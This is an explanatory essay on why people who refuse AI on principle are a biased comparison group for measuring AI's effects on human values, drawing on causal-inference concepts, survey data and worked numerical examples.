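# When People Refuse AI Because of Their Values: Why Refusers Are a Poor Comparison Group for Measuring How AI Changes Values

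## The comparison and the objection to it

About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues. Researchers want to know whether using chatbots changes people's values, meaning the lasting goals that guide their lives, such as independence, tradition and achievement. One experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), reports such changes after only short conversations. But much of the interest is in the effects of years of ordinary use, and the obvious way to study those is a survey that compares the values of people who use AI with the values of people who don't. The objection to this method is that some people avoid AI because of the values being compared.

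In a hypothetical survey, a research team asks 2,000 adults whether they ever use a chatbot and how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, with statements about wanting to make their own decisions. People who never use a chatbot average 5.6, compared with 5.0 for users. The team concludes that AI erodes autonomy, reasoning that people hand small decisions to a machine, get used to it, and come to care less about deciding for themselves.

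The survey would give the same numbers if chatbots had changed nobody's values. Future users could already have averaged 5.0 before any chatbot existed, and future non-users 5.6, because people who prize making up their own minds dislike letting a chatbot do it for them. The numbers would also be the same if users had started at 4.8 and chatbots had *raised* their score to 5.0.

Some people do refuse AI for this sort of reason. *The people who refuse to use AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) quotes a 16-year-old in Arlington, Virginia, who said that "it's part of growing up to learn how to do your own work." In the invented survey she would be a non-user, probably with a high autonomy score, and AI would not have caused that score.

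Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff (2024), in *AI and values*, report a real survey of this kind. They questioned 1,025 German internet users in March 2023 and found no major difference between ChatGPT users and non-users in self-direction, the value closest to autonomy. Non-users cared more about conformity, and users cared more about enjoyment, excitement and power. Kero and colleagues interpret these differences as long-standing values shaping who takes up ChatGPT, rather than ChatGPT changing its users' values. The timing favours their interpretation, since ChatGPT had been public for only about four months, but a single survey at one point in time can't distinguish between the two explanations.

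### Exposure, outcome and counterfactual

In causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with questions of cause and effect, the *exposure* is the thing whose effect a researcher wants to know, here the use of AI. A = 1 means that a person is an *adopter*, someone who uses AI systems such as chatbots, and A = 0 means that they are not. The *outcome* is the thing that the exposure may change, here a person's values when the researcher compares the groups. These are *later values*, or V1. *Baseline values*, or V0, are the values the same person had before they had any chance to use AI. A one-off survey records A and V1 but comes too late to record V0.

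*Covariates*, or X for short, are the other traits a study measures and an analyst can adjust for, such as age, education and income. Adjusting for age roughly means comparing people of the same age.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened under the other choice. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) begins with a patient called Zeus, who receives a new heart and dies five days later. The transplant killed him if he would have been alive on the fifth day without it. Another patient, Hera, also receives a heart and lives, but she would have lived anyway, so the transplant made no difference to her survival.

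V1(1) is a chatbot user's later values with AI, and V1(0) is the later values the same person would have had without it. The effect of AI on the person is the difference, V1(1) − V1(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because the same person cannot both use AI and not use it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks for causal questions, credits the phrase to Holland in 1986.

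So researchers use averages instead. The *effect on adopters* is the average difference between adopters' later values and the values they would have had without AI. The survey records only the later values, so the comparison uses non-users' values in place of the missing ones. In the invented survey, this means assuming that users would have averaged 5.6 if they had never used a chatbot. The conclusion about autonomy depends on that assumption, and nothing in the survey supports it.

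### The causal diagram

A *confounder* makes such an assumption fail. It is usually a variable that causes both the exposure and the outcome, according to the glossary in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of cigarette lighters. People who carry one may have more strokes, even though lighters don't cause strokes, because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also raises their risk of stroke.

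Researchers draw such situations as diagrams, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. For the autonomy survey, one arrow runs from V0 to A, since people who prize autonomy are more likely to turn AI down. Another runs from V0 to V1, since people who prized autonomy three years ago mostly still do. The third runs from A to V1 and represents whatever effect AI itself has on people's values, which is what the researchers want to measure. Covariates such as age can also have arrows into V0, A and V1.

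A and V1 are associated through two routes. One is the arrow from A to V1, and the other goes backwards from A to V0 and then forwards to V1. The survey measures the two routes together and cannot separate them. Even without the arrow from A to V1, meaning that AI had no effect on anybody, users and non-users would still differ in V1.

V0 is more awkward to deal with than smoking because it is the outcome itself at an earlier date. If values are as deeply rooted as they are in the theory behind Kero and colleagues' questionnaire, V0 has a strong effect on V1.

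People often call this problem reverse causation, because values affect AI use where the researcher expected AI use to affect values. If "values" were a single variable, causation would run in both directions, but distinguishing earlier values from later ones leaves only ordinary confounding. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) gives a parallel case from medicine. Exercise may lower a person's body mass index, and a high body mass index may also keep a person from exercising. If a study measures both at the same time, researchers can't tell whether body weight is a cause of the exercise habit or a product of it. Measuring weight a year before exercise makes it more reasonable to treat weight as a cause. Similarly, an autonomy score measured three years into someone's chatbot use could reflect a cause of that use or an effect of it.

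*Confounder* and *covariate* are easy to mix up, and *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) observes that researchers often treat "confounder" as an informal notion. Here a covariate is a column in the dataset, whereas a confounder is a fact about the world, so V0 is a confounder whether or not anyone measured it.

### Why anyone wants a comparison group

Following users alone, without non-users for comparison, would not isolate the effect of AI either, because values also change for other reasons. If a study asked users about autonomy in 2023 and again in 2026, it could not attribute any change in their answers to AI, since in those three years they also grew older, changed jobs and lived through the same news as everyone else.

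Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of a population in which each person has a personal AI assistant. It contains no human data, but it lays out the bookkeeping well. At each step a person's values change by the sum of four terms:

- a small random wander
- a pull towards the average values of the person's neighbours in a social network
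- a pull towards the assistant's stored picture of the person's values
- a pull towards whatever values currently work best in the surrounding society, a target that drifts and occasionally jumps

A before-and-after survey of users measures the sum of all four terms, only one of which is the effect of AI. In this model, the assistant learns its picture of a person from their past, so it tends to keep their values where they were. Users whose society's values are changing could therefore show little change over three years because of AI, and without a comparison group, researchers would conclude that AI had no effect.

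A group with less exposure to AI provides an estimate of how much users' values would have changed without it. If similar people who don't use chatbots fell by 0.3 points on autonomy over the same years, a 0.3-point drop among users is no evidence that chatbots caused it. If the non-users' scores fell and the users' scores didn't, AI may have prevented a drop.

The comparison depends on the people being similar, and the same model shows why that similarity is hard to get. Tomašev and colleagues set the probability that a person uses the assistant at exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ determines how quickly use falls as that distance grows. So even in a model of how AI influences values, values also influence whether people use AI, though the motive there is poor fit rather than a principled refusal.

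It is also more accurate to call refusers "less exposed" than "unexposed". They still read what other people wrote with chatbots, and their friends may be adopters. Hernán and Robins use the term *interference* for cases where one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. In their example, Zeus might have survived his heart transplant if Hera's transplant had not upset him. With interference, a person's "values without AI" are not well defined until the researcher specifies how many people around them use it.

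### Principled refusers and other non-adopters

Non-users differ in why they don't use AI. A *principled refuser* could use AI but declines because of their values. An *other non-adopter* goes without AI for reasons unrelated to the values under study, such as lack of access, need or skill.

The Arlington student is a principled refuser. Stanford's business school describes survey participants who never let AI write their answers, and many of them are probably principled refusers too. The researcher Janet Xu heard a "moral inflection" in their explanations, as if using AI would be cheating. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), some scientists who write code give ethical reasons for avoiding AI, from its environmental impact to a sense that professionals ought to write their programs themselves.

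Other non-adopters differ from principled refusers. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed Italian-speaking volunteers for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* and found that about 40% of non-users cited a lack of competence. The non-users were also much older than the users and less likely to hold a degree. For a retired man who has never worked out how to open the app, the arrow from V0 to A is missing or weak. His values may well differ from users' values because he grew up in another time and left school earlier, but age and schooling are part of X, so an analyst can compare him with users of the same age and education. The objection applies in full only to principled refusers.

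In practice the two kinds of people are hard to tell apart. Gottfried and colleagues offered non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots, none of which was a moral objection. The most common reason was lack of interest, which someone might give because they have no need of a chatbot or because they find the idea degrading.

Measures of how much people use AI also fail to distinguish refusers from careful users. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, studied students at a public university in the United States. Principled refusers scored near zero on scales of reliance on AI, which made them look like students who use AI sparingly and with care. Only their answers to open-ended questions showed the difference. Sparing users decide case by case, weighing the assignment, the instructor's policy and the time left, while refusers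 have already decided not to use AI. Hossain therefore wants future questionnaires to separate ethical refusal from careful restraint, low exposure and disability-related reasons before researchers use near-zero scores in a regression.

Someone who refuses AI because of its environmental impact is an intermediate case. The refusal is principled, but it may have had nothing to do with autonomy. The objection applies fully to this person in a study of environmental values. In a study of autonomy, it applies only to the extent that environmental concern and valuing autonomy are correlated.

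### A strong version and a weaker one

The objection comes in two strengths, and it is easy to slide from one to the other in the middle of an argument.

In its strong form, the objection is that no adjustment can make the comparison between adopters and principled refusers valid. On this view, refusing on principle is a way of acting on certain values, not just a trait that accompanies them. Even if a refuser and an adopter gave identical answers to every question, the refusal would still reveal a difference that the questions missed, perhaps in how firmly each held the value or how much inconvenience each would bear for it. A better questionnaire would have the same problem, because a refuser and an adopter who matched on it would still differ in some way it missed.

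The weaker version of the objection is that adjusting for the covariates surveys usually collect does not make the comparison valid. Two forty-year-old nurses with the same degree and salary can disagree completely about whether a machine should write a letter of condolence, yet adjusting for age, education and income treats them as interchangeable. This version leaves open whether adjusting for their values would work if someone had asked about those values before either nurse had seen a chatbot.

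VanderWeele defines covariates as *sufficient* to control for confounding if, among people with the same covariates, exposure is independent of the outcomes they would have had with it or without it. Here, that means the values a person would later hold with AI use, V1(1), and without it, V1(0), must each be independent of actual AI use, A, among people with the same covariates. The weaker version of the objection is that age, education and income don't suffice, and the strong version is that no list of measurements could.

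VanderWeele also cautions that nobody can be certain that observational data are free of confounding. This is also true of studies of diet and exercise, and it does not establish the strong version of the objection, because failing to prove that a list of covariates is sufficient does not show that no list is. If only the weaker version is right, surveying people's values before they start using AI might repair the comparison. If the strong version is right, that survey would not help, and researchers would need variation in AI use that is unrelated to people's values.

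## Evidence that values lead people to refuse AI

Principled refusal can bias a real survey's comparison of AI users and non-users only if people's values come before their refusal and principled refusers make up enough of the non-users to move the average. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good, though it has one gap. Many surveys bear on the second, but few asked non-users whether they had a moral objection.

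### Moral opposition and later use

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026), a psychology preprint, provides the most direct test. Moralizing AI means treating its use as a matter of right and wrong, whatever its costs and benefits. Someone with a practical objection, such as that chatbots invent facts, would presumably drop it if chatbots stopped doing so, while someone who has moralized AI would still object.

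Researchers asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, and between 6% and 44% of participants opposed each use outright. Most of these opponents showed signs of a moral objection. They would still be opposed if AI proved beneficial, they thought a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and they thought the rule held for everybody, not just themselves. If more than half of the opponents of each use had a moral objection, then moral objectors make up at least 3% of Americans for the least controversial use and at least 22% for the most controversial.

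That "if" matters because an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported an exception. Most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four applications it covered (AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI). The fourth was apparently chatbots, judging by the list in a summary that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. Most surveys of users and non-users ask about chatbots, so the moral share of opposition may be lowest for the application where researchers most need to know it.

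However, people's opinions about different applications of AI are correlated. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a few unmeasured variables could explain the answers to many questions, and a model with a single variable fitted best. People who condemn AI art also tend to condemn legal AI, although a bad painting and a bad contract carry very different practical risks. This suggests that people have a general moral attitude to AI, which could keep someone from using chatbots even if they first came to oppose AI because of art.

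The findings so far do not measure whether people refuse AI. To measure that, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues went back to participants from two of their surveys, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a task in which using AI would have benefited them. Another version of the abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a grading task. Participants whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. (On a bell-shaped scale, a person one standard deviation above the average moralizes AI more than about 84% of people do.) If an average participant used AI for ten items, a participant one standard deviation above would use it for about six, and one two standard deviations above would use it for three or four if the drop is proportional.

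The order of events matters most for the causal diagram. The moral view came before the behaviour, in some cases by nineteen months, which is too long for a passing irritation with AI to explain. Participants also gave something up by refusing, so the result does not come only from people who had no use for AI.

This result does not fully establish the arrow from V0 to A, because the moral view came before the grading task but not necessarily before the participant's first contact with AI. A participant might have tried a chatbot, disliked it, stopped using it, and only then decided that it was wrong.

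The follow-up shows that people who condemn AI later use it less, but not that older values lead people to condemn it. A moralization score measures what a person thinks of AI, whereas V0 covers values such as autonomy and tradition, which people held long before chatbots. A two-study version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* identified individual differences that predict opposition to particular uses of AI, but a survey that collects traits and opinions together cannot establish which came first.

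The preprint's study of news headlines suggests that the moral view is newer than the values. The researchers measured moral language in 69,890 American headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found AI moralized about as much as genetically modified food and vaccines. Moral language about AI surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Headlines record what journalists write, not what readers believe, but few people probably had a moral position on chatbots before they had heard of one. People probably formed that position by applying older values to a new technology during a public argument about it. If the argument also made some refusers care more about autonomy, then even their 2026 scores don't quite reflect their baseline values.

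### How many non-users refuse on principle

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that people who moralize AI typically defend their opposition in practical terms. This makes surveys that ask people why they oppose AI hard to interpret, because someone who complains about accuracy might still oppose AI however accurate it became.

Fortune (2026) interviewed a lawyer who has tried AI for legal research and finds that it makes things up, even when the tool is custom-built for lawyers. Her objection may be only practical, and courts do object to invented cases. To find out whether she also has a moral objection, a survey would have to ask whether she would use a tool that never invented a case. Assuming the answer would be a mistake, because a theory that treats every practical complaint as a disguised moral one can't be disproved.

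The Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues did not offer moral objection as a reason for not using chatbots, so it can't show what share of non-users refuse on moral grounds. Among the 51% of U.S. adults who never use chatbots, 60% called lack of interest a major reason, 54% worries about personal information, 45% distrust of the answers' accuracy, 29% not knowing how to use them, and only 3% fear of other people's judgment. If most non-users are uninterested for reasons unrelated to the values under study, then those values did not lead most of the comparison group to avoid AI.

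Gottfried and colleagues also asked how likely non-users were to start within a year, and 40% of them, or about a fifth of all U.S. adults, said "not at all". This answer is weak evidence that someone refuses on principle, because a retired man with no use for a chatbot can be just as sure about next year as someone who thinks chatbots are wrong. Among people aged 65 and over, 77% never use chatbots, compared with 34% of people under 30.

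Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, have a better measure of deliberate refusal. They analysed a U.S. Census Bureau survey of 7,209 adults that asked whether respondents had actively opted out of using AI. Of the 2,062 non-users who answered yes or no, 32.4% said they had. Non-users made up 42.9% of adults in the survey, so about 14% of all adults had opted out, or about 11% if non-users who didn't answer yes or no are counted as passive.

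These figures could be too high or too low. The survey had no question about people's reasons, and some people opt out because they worry about privacy, which may have nothing to do with autonomy or faith. But people counted as non-users only if nobody in their household had used AI, so a woman who refuses on principle would not be counted among the refusers if her husband plans holidays with ChatGPT.

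Ford and Ford found that people who opt out of AI differ from non-users in general. AI use rises steeply with education and income and falls with age. Other things equal, people with graduate degrees were 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than people who had not gone to college. Among non-users, however, education had no statistically significant relation to opting out. Income and age had no systematic relation to it either, except that people over 70 opted out much less. Women opted out more often than men, by 7.5 percentage points, and Asian non-users opted out far less often than white ones. The difference between passive and deliberate non-users therefore appears in statistical data as well as in interviews.

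Ford and Ford also cite Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of 100,000 Danish workers, in which telling workers what AI could do changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they adopted it. Ford and Ford interpret this as deliberate choice. They may be right, but the survey also found that the main barriers were employers' restrictions and the need for training, which information doesn't remove.

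Only one of these surveys asked about ethics directly. Gallup, the polling company, surveyed American employees whose organizations make AI available, and 43% of those who don't use it said they were ethically opposed to it. The same share had concerns about privacy and security, and 46% preferred to keep working the way they do now. People could evidently give several reasons. Privacy concerns were nearly as common (38%) among employees who use AI only occasionally. Ethical opposition and doubt about whether AI is useful were the two things that set complete non-users apart from occasional users.

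Gallup's workplace figures come from a large sample, with 23,717 employees in the February 2026 round described in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026). But the 43% applies only to employees who have access to AI at work and don't use it. Colleagues and managers have probably already persuaded those who were merely indifferent to try it, leaving objectors as a larger share of the remaining non-users. Some of these non-users may also use a chatbot at home.

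A broader sample gives lower figures. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 517 American non-users for their main reasons for not using AI. Its summary, *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI*, reports that 53% said they don't need it and 38% said they don't trust it. 27% cited concern about AI's impact on society, the option closest to a moral objection, and 12% cited concern about the environment. Respondents could choose more than one reason, so these last two groups overlap to an unknown extent.

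The gap between 27% and 43% is partly due to wording, but it probably also reflects how far AI has spread in each group. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) records that the share of American adults who never use AI professionally fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% in November. If a constant 12% of adults would refuse under any circumstances, they would have made up 21% of non-users in April and 27% in November. If non-use fell to 20%, they would make up 60% of non-users. The comparison group gets worse as AI spreads because people with no objection leave it and refusers remain.

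As a rough estimate, between a tenth and a fifth of American adults avoid AI at least partly on moral grounds. The lower end comes from the Census figures. Multiplying Pew's 51% by Verasight's 27% gives 14%, and multiplying it by Gallup's 43% gives 22%, which is surely too high for the reasons above. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the moralization study, also calls the people who moralize AI a minority in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). This minority could still easily be a third of non-users. The relevant number is smaller again for a study of one particular value.

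*AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026. According to the King's College London summary, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% deliberately limit how much AI they use, including some who feel positive about it. Privacy and security was the most common reason (29%), followed by a preference for current ways of working (22%). Members of Generation Z are more likely than older people to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use. Many people who limit their use count as adopters in a survey that asks whether people ever use AI. So if values lead people to limit AI as well as to refuse it, they also affect comparisons between heavy and light users.

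In the same survey, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. This is another reason to call refusers less exposed rather than unexposed. A refuser who never opens ChatGPT still can't easily avoid the AI summary above her search results or the chatbot that answers her bank's customer service line.

### Autonomy, authenticity and labor

The evidence so far concerns moral objections in general. It gets thinner when one asks which values people are acting on.

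There is surprisingly little evidence that people refuse AI to protect their autonomy, the value used in the invented survey. In the German survey by Kero and colleagues, users and non-users had similar self-direction scores. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the survey came so soon after ChatGPT's launch that many non-users had probably just not tried it yet. In Gallup's survey, 46% of non-users said they prefer their own way of working, but 36% of occasional users gave the same reason, so it looks more like habit than principle.

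Some people may refuse AI because they resent having it forced on them, which is a different kind of concern for autonomy. Ford and Ford found that people who work from home were more likely than others to use AI, but that those who didn't use it were also about 10 points more likely than other non-users to have opted out. They suggest that some of these workers feel AI is being imposed on their working lives, though this is a guess, since the Census survey didn't ask. If that is right, the value behind these workers' refusal is a dislike of being pushed around, which a questionnaire about wanting to make one's own decisions might not measure.

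The evidence that concern for authenticity leads people to refuse AI is stronger. For art and companionship, among other uses, most opponents objected regardless of the risks and benefits. Someone with a practical objection to AI art would presumably drop it if the pictures got good enough. An objection that persists however good the pictures get is probably about who made them. The scientists mentioned earlier who think professionals ought to write their own programs hold a similar view about code. But an illustrator who objects to AI art for this reason could still ask a chatbot for help with a tax form, and a survey that covers only chatbots would then record her as an adopter.

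Valuing human work is different from fearing for one's own job. In the Census data, 24% of AI users worried about how AI would affect their careers. Such fear can even lead people to take up AI, since workers who expect to compete with AI users have a reason to learn it. Only users were asked this question, so the data can't show whether non-users worry more. Verasight's category for concern about society may include people who refuse AI out of solidarity with workers it could replace, but it would also include people concerned about misinformation or surveillance.

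### Religion

The Vatican warned in 2025 against putting artifacts in the place of God, and in 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned against relying on AI as an oracle. When a Catholic website launched an AI "priest" in 2024, public backlash led it to remove the character's clerical title within two days. From these examples alone, one would expect to find few religious people among AI users, at least for moral questions.

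Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), who recount these episodes in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found the opposite. In two preregistered studies, they asked 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 in September how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from never to at least once a day. More religious participants did so more often. The correlation with how religious participants said they were was 0.21 in the first study and 0.27 in the second, and the correlation with how often they prayed and attended services was 0.31 and 0.33. These correlations are modest, and even the largest accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. But they changed little when the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. In both studies, each extra point on the seven-point scale of religious practice was still associated with an increase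 of about 0.3 points on the scale of how often people asked chatbots.

The reason seems to be that religious people seek moral advice more often in general. Zheng and colleagues also measured how often participants consulted thirteen other sources, none of them religious or AI. This general habit accounted for most of the link between religious practice and asking a chatbot (81% in the first study and 66% in the second, when they considered it alone). A belief that chatbots are trustworthy moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. On this account, religious people consult chatbots in addition to the friends and relatives they already ask.

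These findings are limited as evidence about refusal. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take paid online surveys, and somebody who refuses new technology for religious reasons is unlikely to have an account. The studies asked only about moral advice, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be specific to moral uses of AI. The studies also measured everything at one time, so they cannot show whether religious practice leads people to chatbots. The reverse seems less likely, if only because exposure to robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment in an experiment that Zheng and colleagues cite.

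Still, the direction of the result matters for the objection, because a survey that compared people who ask chatbots for moral advice with people who don't would find the first group more religious. An analyst could then conclude that chatbots make people devout, which would be the same mistake as in the autonomy survey, but in the opposite direction. The result also doesn't rule out religious refusal, because a correlation averages over everybody in the sample. A small number of believers could refuse AI out of religious duty while most other believers ask it for advice.

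## How refusal on principle distorts the comparison

A little algebra shows what principled refusers do to a comparison. Suppose for now that everyone with A = 0 is a principled refuser. A survey then gives the average later values of adopters minus those of refusers:

E[V1 | A = 1] − E[V1 | A = 0]

E stands for an average and the upright bar for "among", so E[V1 | A = 1] is the average of V1 among adopters. Adopters used AI, so their later values are V1(1). Refusers didn't, so theirs are V1(0), and the difference becomes

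E[V1(1) | A = 1] − E[V1(0) | A = 0]

These averages describe different people under different conditions. To separate the two, subtract E[V1(0) | A = 1], the average values adopters would have had without AI, and add it back again. The total stays the same, but the terms now fall into two groups:

observed difference = E[V1(1) − V1(0) | A = 1] + (E[V1(0) | A = 1] − E[V1(0) | A = 0])

The term before the plus sign is the effect on adopters. The term in round brackets is the *selection gap*, which is how much adopters' later values would differ from refusers' if neither group had used AI. If refusers value autonomy more to begin with, the selection gap in autonomy is negative.

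The textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* derives the same equation for hospitals. In the U.S. National Health Interview Survey of 2005, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who hadn't averaged 2.07. Sick people are more likely to go to hospital, so this difference doesn't show that hospitals make people sicker. The survey would show the same 0.71-point difference if treatment did nothing and the selection gap were 0.71, or if treatment improved patients' scores by 0.3 and the gap were 1.01.

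A bigger survey wouldn't help either. The hospital difference was already 59 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Adding respondents would only give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two terms.

An analyst might instead want to know how using AI would change refusers. The relevant selection gap is then the difference between the two groups' values if both used AI. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines both gaps and states that without random assignment they can be arbitrarily large, especially if the outcome has no upper or lower limit. Random assignment makes both gaps zero on average because people's values no longer influence who uses AI. The effect of using AI is also hard to define for principled refusers, because the analyst has to specify what gets them to use a chatbot. An order from a boss, for example, might affect a refuser's feelings about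 autonomy regardless of what the chatbot does.

### A gap of 1.81 with no effect

Suppose that autonomy values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that everyone above 1 refuses AI, everyone else adopts it, and nobody's values would change without AI. Then 15.9% of people are refusers.

The average of everyone above a cutoff on this curve is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share of people above it. At 1 the height is 0.242, so refusers average 0.242 / 0.1587, or 1.53. Adopters average −0.242 / 0.8413, or −0.29. The groups are 1.81 standard deviations apart (before rounding), more than twice the 0.8 that psychologists conventionally call large, even though AI has not changed anyone's values.

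If AI lowers every adopter's autonomy by 0.1, adopters average −0.39 and the difference between them and refusers grows to 1.91. Selection accounts for 95% of that difference, so a researcher who attributed all of it to AI would report an effect 19 times its true size. If AI instead raises every adopter's autonomy by 0.1, the difference shrinks to 1.71, and the same researcher would still report that AI lowers autonomy.

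Moving the cutoff doesn't remove the problem. If half of people refuse, the gap is 1.60, the smallest any cutoff can produce. If only the top 2.3% refuse, the gap is 2.43, because the few refusers are more extreme.

The sharp cutoff is less realistic, because people refuse AI for many reasons and plenty of people who care about autonomy use it anyway. A softer version assumes that each person has an overall reluctance to use AI, also on a bell curve, and that the most reluctant 15.9% refuse. If reluctance and autonomy are jointly normal with a correlation of r, the gap is r × 1.81, which is 0.54 for a correlation of 0.3 and 0.18 for a correlation of 0.1. Even at the lower correlation, a real drop of 0.1 among adopters would make up only about a third of the observed difference.

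Including non-users who aren't refusers shrinks the gap further. If a third of non-users refuse on principle, and the rest care about autonomy as much as adopters do on average, the gap between all users and all non-users is a third as large, which is 0.60 with the sharp cutoff or 0.18 with a correlation of 0.3. The 1.81 figure comes from an extreme case, in which adopters are compared with refusers alone and a single value determines who refuses.

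As AI spreads, however, refusers make up a larger share of non-users, and the dilution weakens. With the sharp cutoff, the gap is 0.36 when refusers are a fifth of non-users and 1.09 when they are three fifths. A researcher who repeated the same survey every year would see the gap between users and non-users widen, and could easily mistake this for the growing influence of AI.

### Does the comparison condition on the outcome?

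Some people would object more bluntly that a comparison with refusers *conditions on the outcome*, meaning that it sorts people by the values it is supposed to explain. A drug trial that labelled patients "treated" because they had recovered would be worthless. Whether a comparison with refusers is as bad as that depends on *when* people held the values that made them refuse.

If people refused AI because of their baseline values (V0), then the groups were divided by V0 and not by V1, which came later. This is ordinary confounding, as when smoking explains why people who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer, though the 1.81 example shows how severe it can be.

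If people's current values determine who counts as a refuser, then refusers are a poor comparison group, because the values the researcher is measuring as the outcome also determine which group each person is in.

"Selection bias" has two meanings, which makes this harder to see. Björk, Nilsson and colleagues (2020), in *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research*, trace one to the economist Heckman, who studied how people select themselves into an exposure. In the epidemiologists' sense, which Hernán and his colleagues popularized, selection bias comes from conditioning on a common effect of exposure and outcome, while a common *cause* of the two produces confounding. The selection gap is selection bias in the economists' sense. A reader who assumes the epidemiologists' sense may conclude that the survey has conditioned on something affected by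 V1, which doesn't follow.

The term "reverse causation" is no clearer. Sallis, Palmer and colleagues call it a specific form of confounding in *Using allele scores to identify confounding by reverse causation* (2022), whereas Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding say in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2010) that they don't consider it confounding. For AI, separating V0 from V1 settles most of this disagreement. But the causal diagram for the autonomy survey had no arrow from V1 to A, because it treated the decision to use AI as made once, before V1.

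Some cases of confounding closely resemble reverse causation. *Reverse causation bias*, a simulation study of drug safety, describes a rare skin lymphoma that doctors can at first mistake for eczema. When steroid creams fail, they may prescribe tacrolimus ointment. The correct diagnosis can take years, and by then the ointment looks like a cause of the cancer, when in fact an early stage of the cancer led to the prescription. A growing concern for autonomy could work the same way. Someone might start to worry about autonomy in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, turn down chatbots in 2024 because of that worry, and score high on concern for autonomy in a 2026 survey. This is still confounding, but a baseline score from 2022 would miss it.

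### People who start and then quit

Björk and colleagues classify selection partly by when it happens, and their examples from work and smoking carry over to AI. Healthy people are more likely to get a job, much as people with certain values are more likely to take up AI. Smokers who develop a bad cough are more likely to quit, so those who keep smoking are the ones who tolerate it best. The outcome being studied can also change a person's later exposure, which Björk and colleagues call reversed causality.

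When people quit using AI, comparing users with non-users can reverse the apparent direction of AI's effect. Suppose 1,000 people start using AI, and all rate the importance of autonomy at 5 out of 7. AI doesn't change the ratings of 900 of them. It leads the other 100 to value autonomy more, raising their ratings to 6, and they quit. A researcher who then surveys all 1,000 finds that users average 5 and non-users average 6, and concludes that AI makes people value autonomy less. In fact, AI raised the group's average rating by 0.1 points.

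Adding 1,000 people who never tried AI, and who also score 5, makes the error smaller but doesn't correct it:

| How the researcher sorts people | Users' average | Non-users' average | Users minus non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current use | 5.00 (900 people) | 5.09 (1,100 people) | −0.09 |
| By whether they ever used AI | 5.10 (1,000 people) | 5.00 (1,000 people) | +0.10 |

The decomposition doesn't apply to the first row because it assumes that non-users' later values are V1(0), their values without AI. The 100 quitters have used AI, and it changed their values. Knowing everyone's baseline values wouldn't help, since all 2,000 people started at 5. Asking about past use does help, so this problem is easier to fix than confounding by baseline values. But the problem is also easy to overlook, because "Do you use AI?" seems like a sufficient question.

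Sorting people by whether they ever used AI groups someone who gave up after a week with someone who has used a chatbot daily for three years. If people who prize autonomy never start, the second row also has a selection gap.

Alcohol researchers call this problem the "sick quitter" effect. Using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, Sallis and colleagues found that former drinkers reported more depression than current drinkers, which could suggest that moderate drinking protects against depression. To test whether depression affects drinking instead, the researchers gave each participant a score based on genetic variants linked to depression. People have these variants from conception, so drinking can't have caused them. Participants with higher scores were more likely to have been drinkers at some point, but also more likely to have stopped. Depression therefore seems to lead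 some drinkers to give up alcohol.

Depressed drinkers may have been prone to depression before their first drink, whereas the hypothetical 100 people quit because AI itself changed their values. But both groups end up among the non-users, where they distort the apparent effects of continued use.

The review *Alcohol consumption* reports that the "non-drinker" group in many studies mixes people who stopped because they were ill, people whose genes make alcohol unpleasant, and people who abstain for religious, cultural or personal reasons. *The Association between Alcohol Exposure and Self-Reported Health Status* notes that analysts have more often grouped former drinkers with lifetime abstainers than separated them. AI non-users are a similar mixture of people who quit, people who refuse on principle, and people who haven't adopted AI for other reasons.

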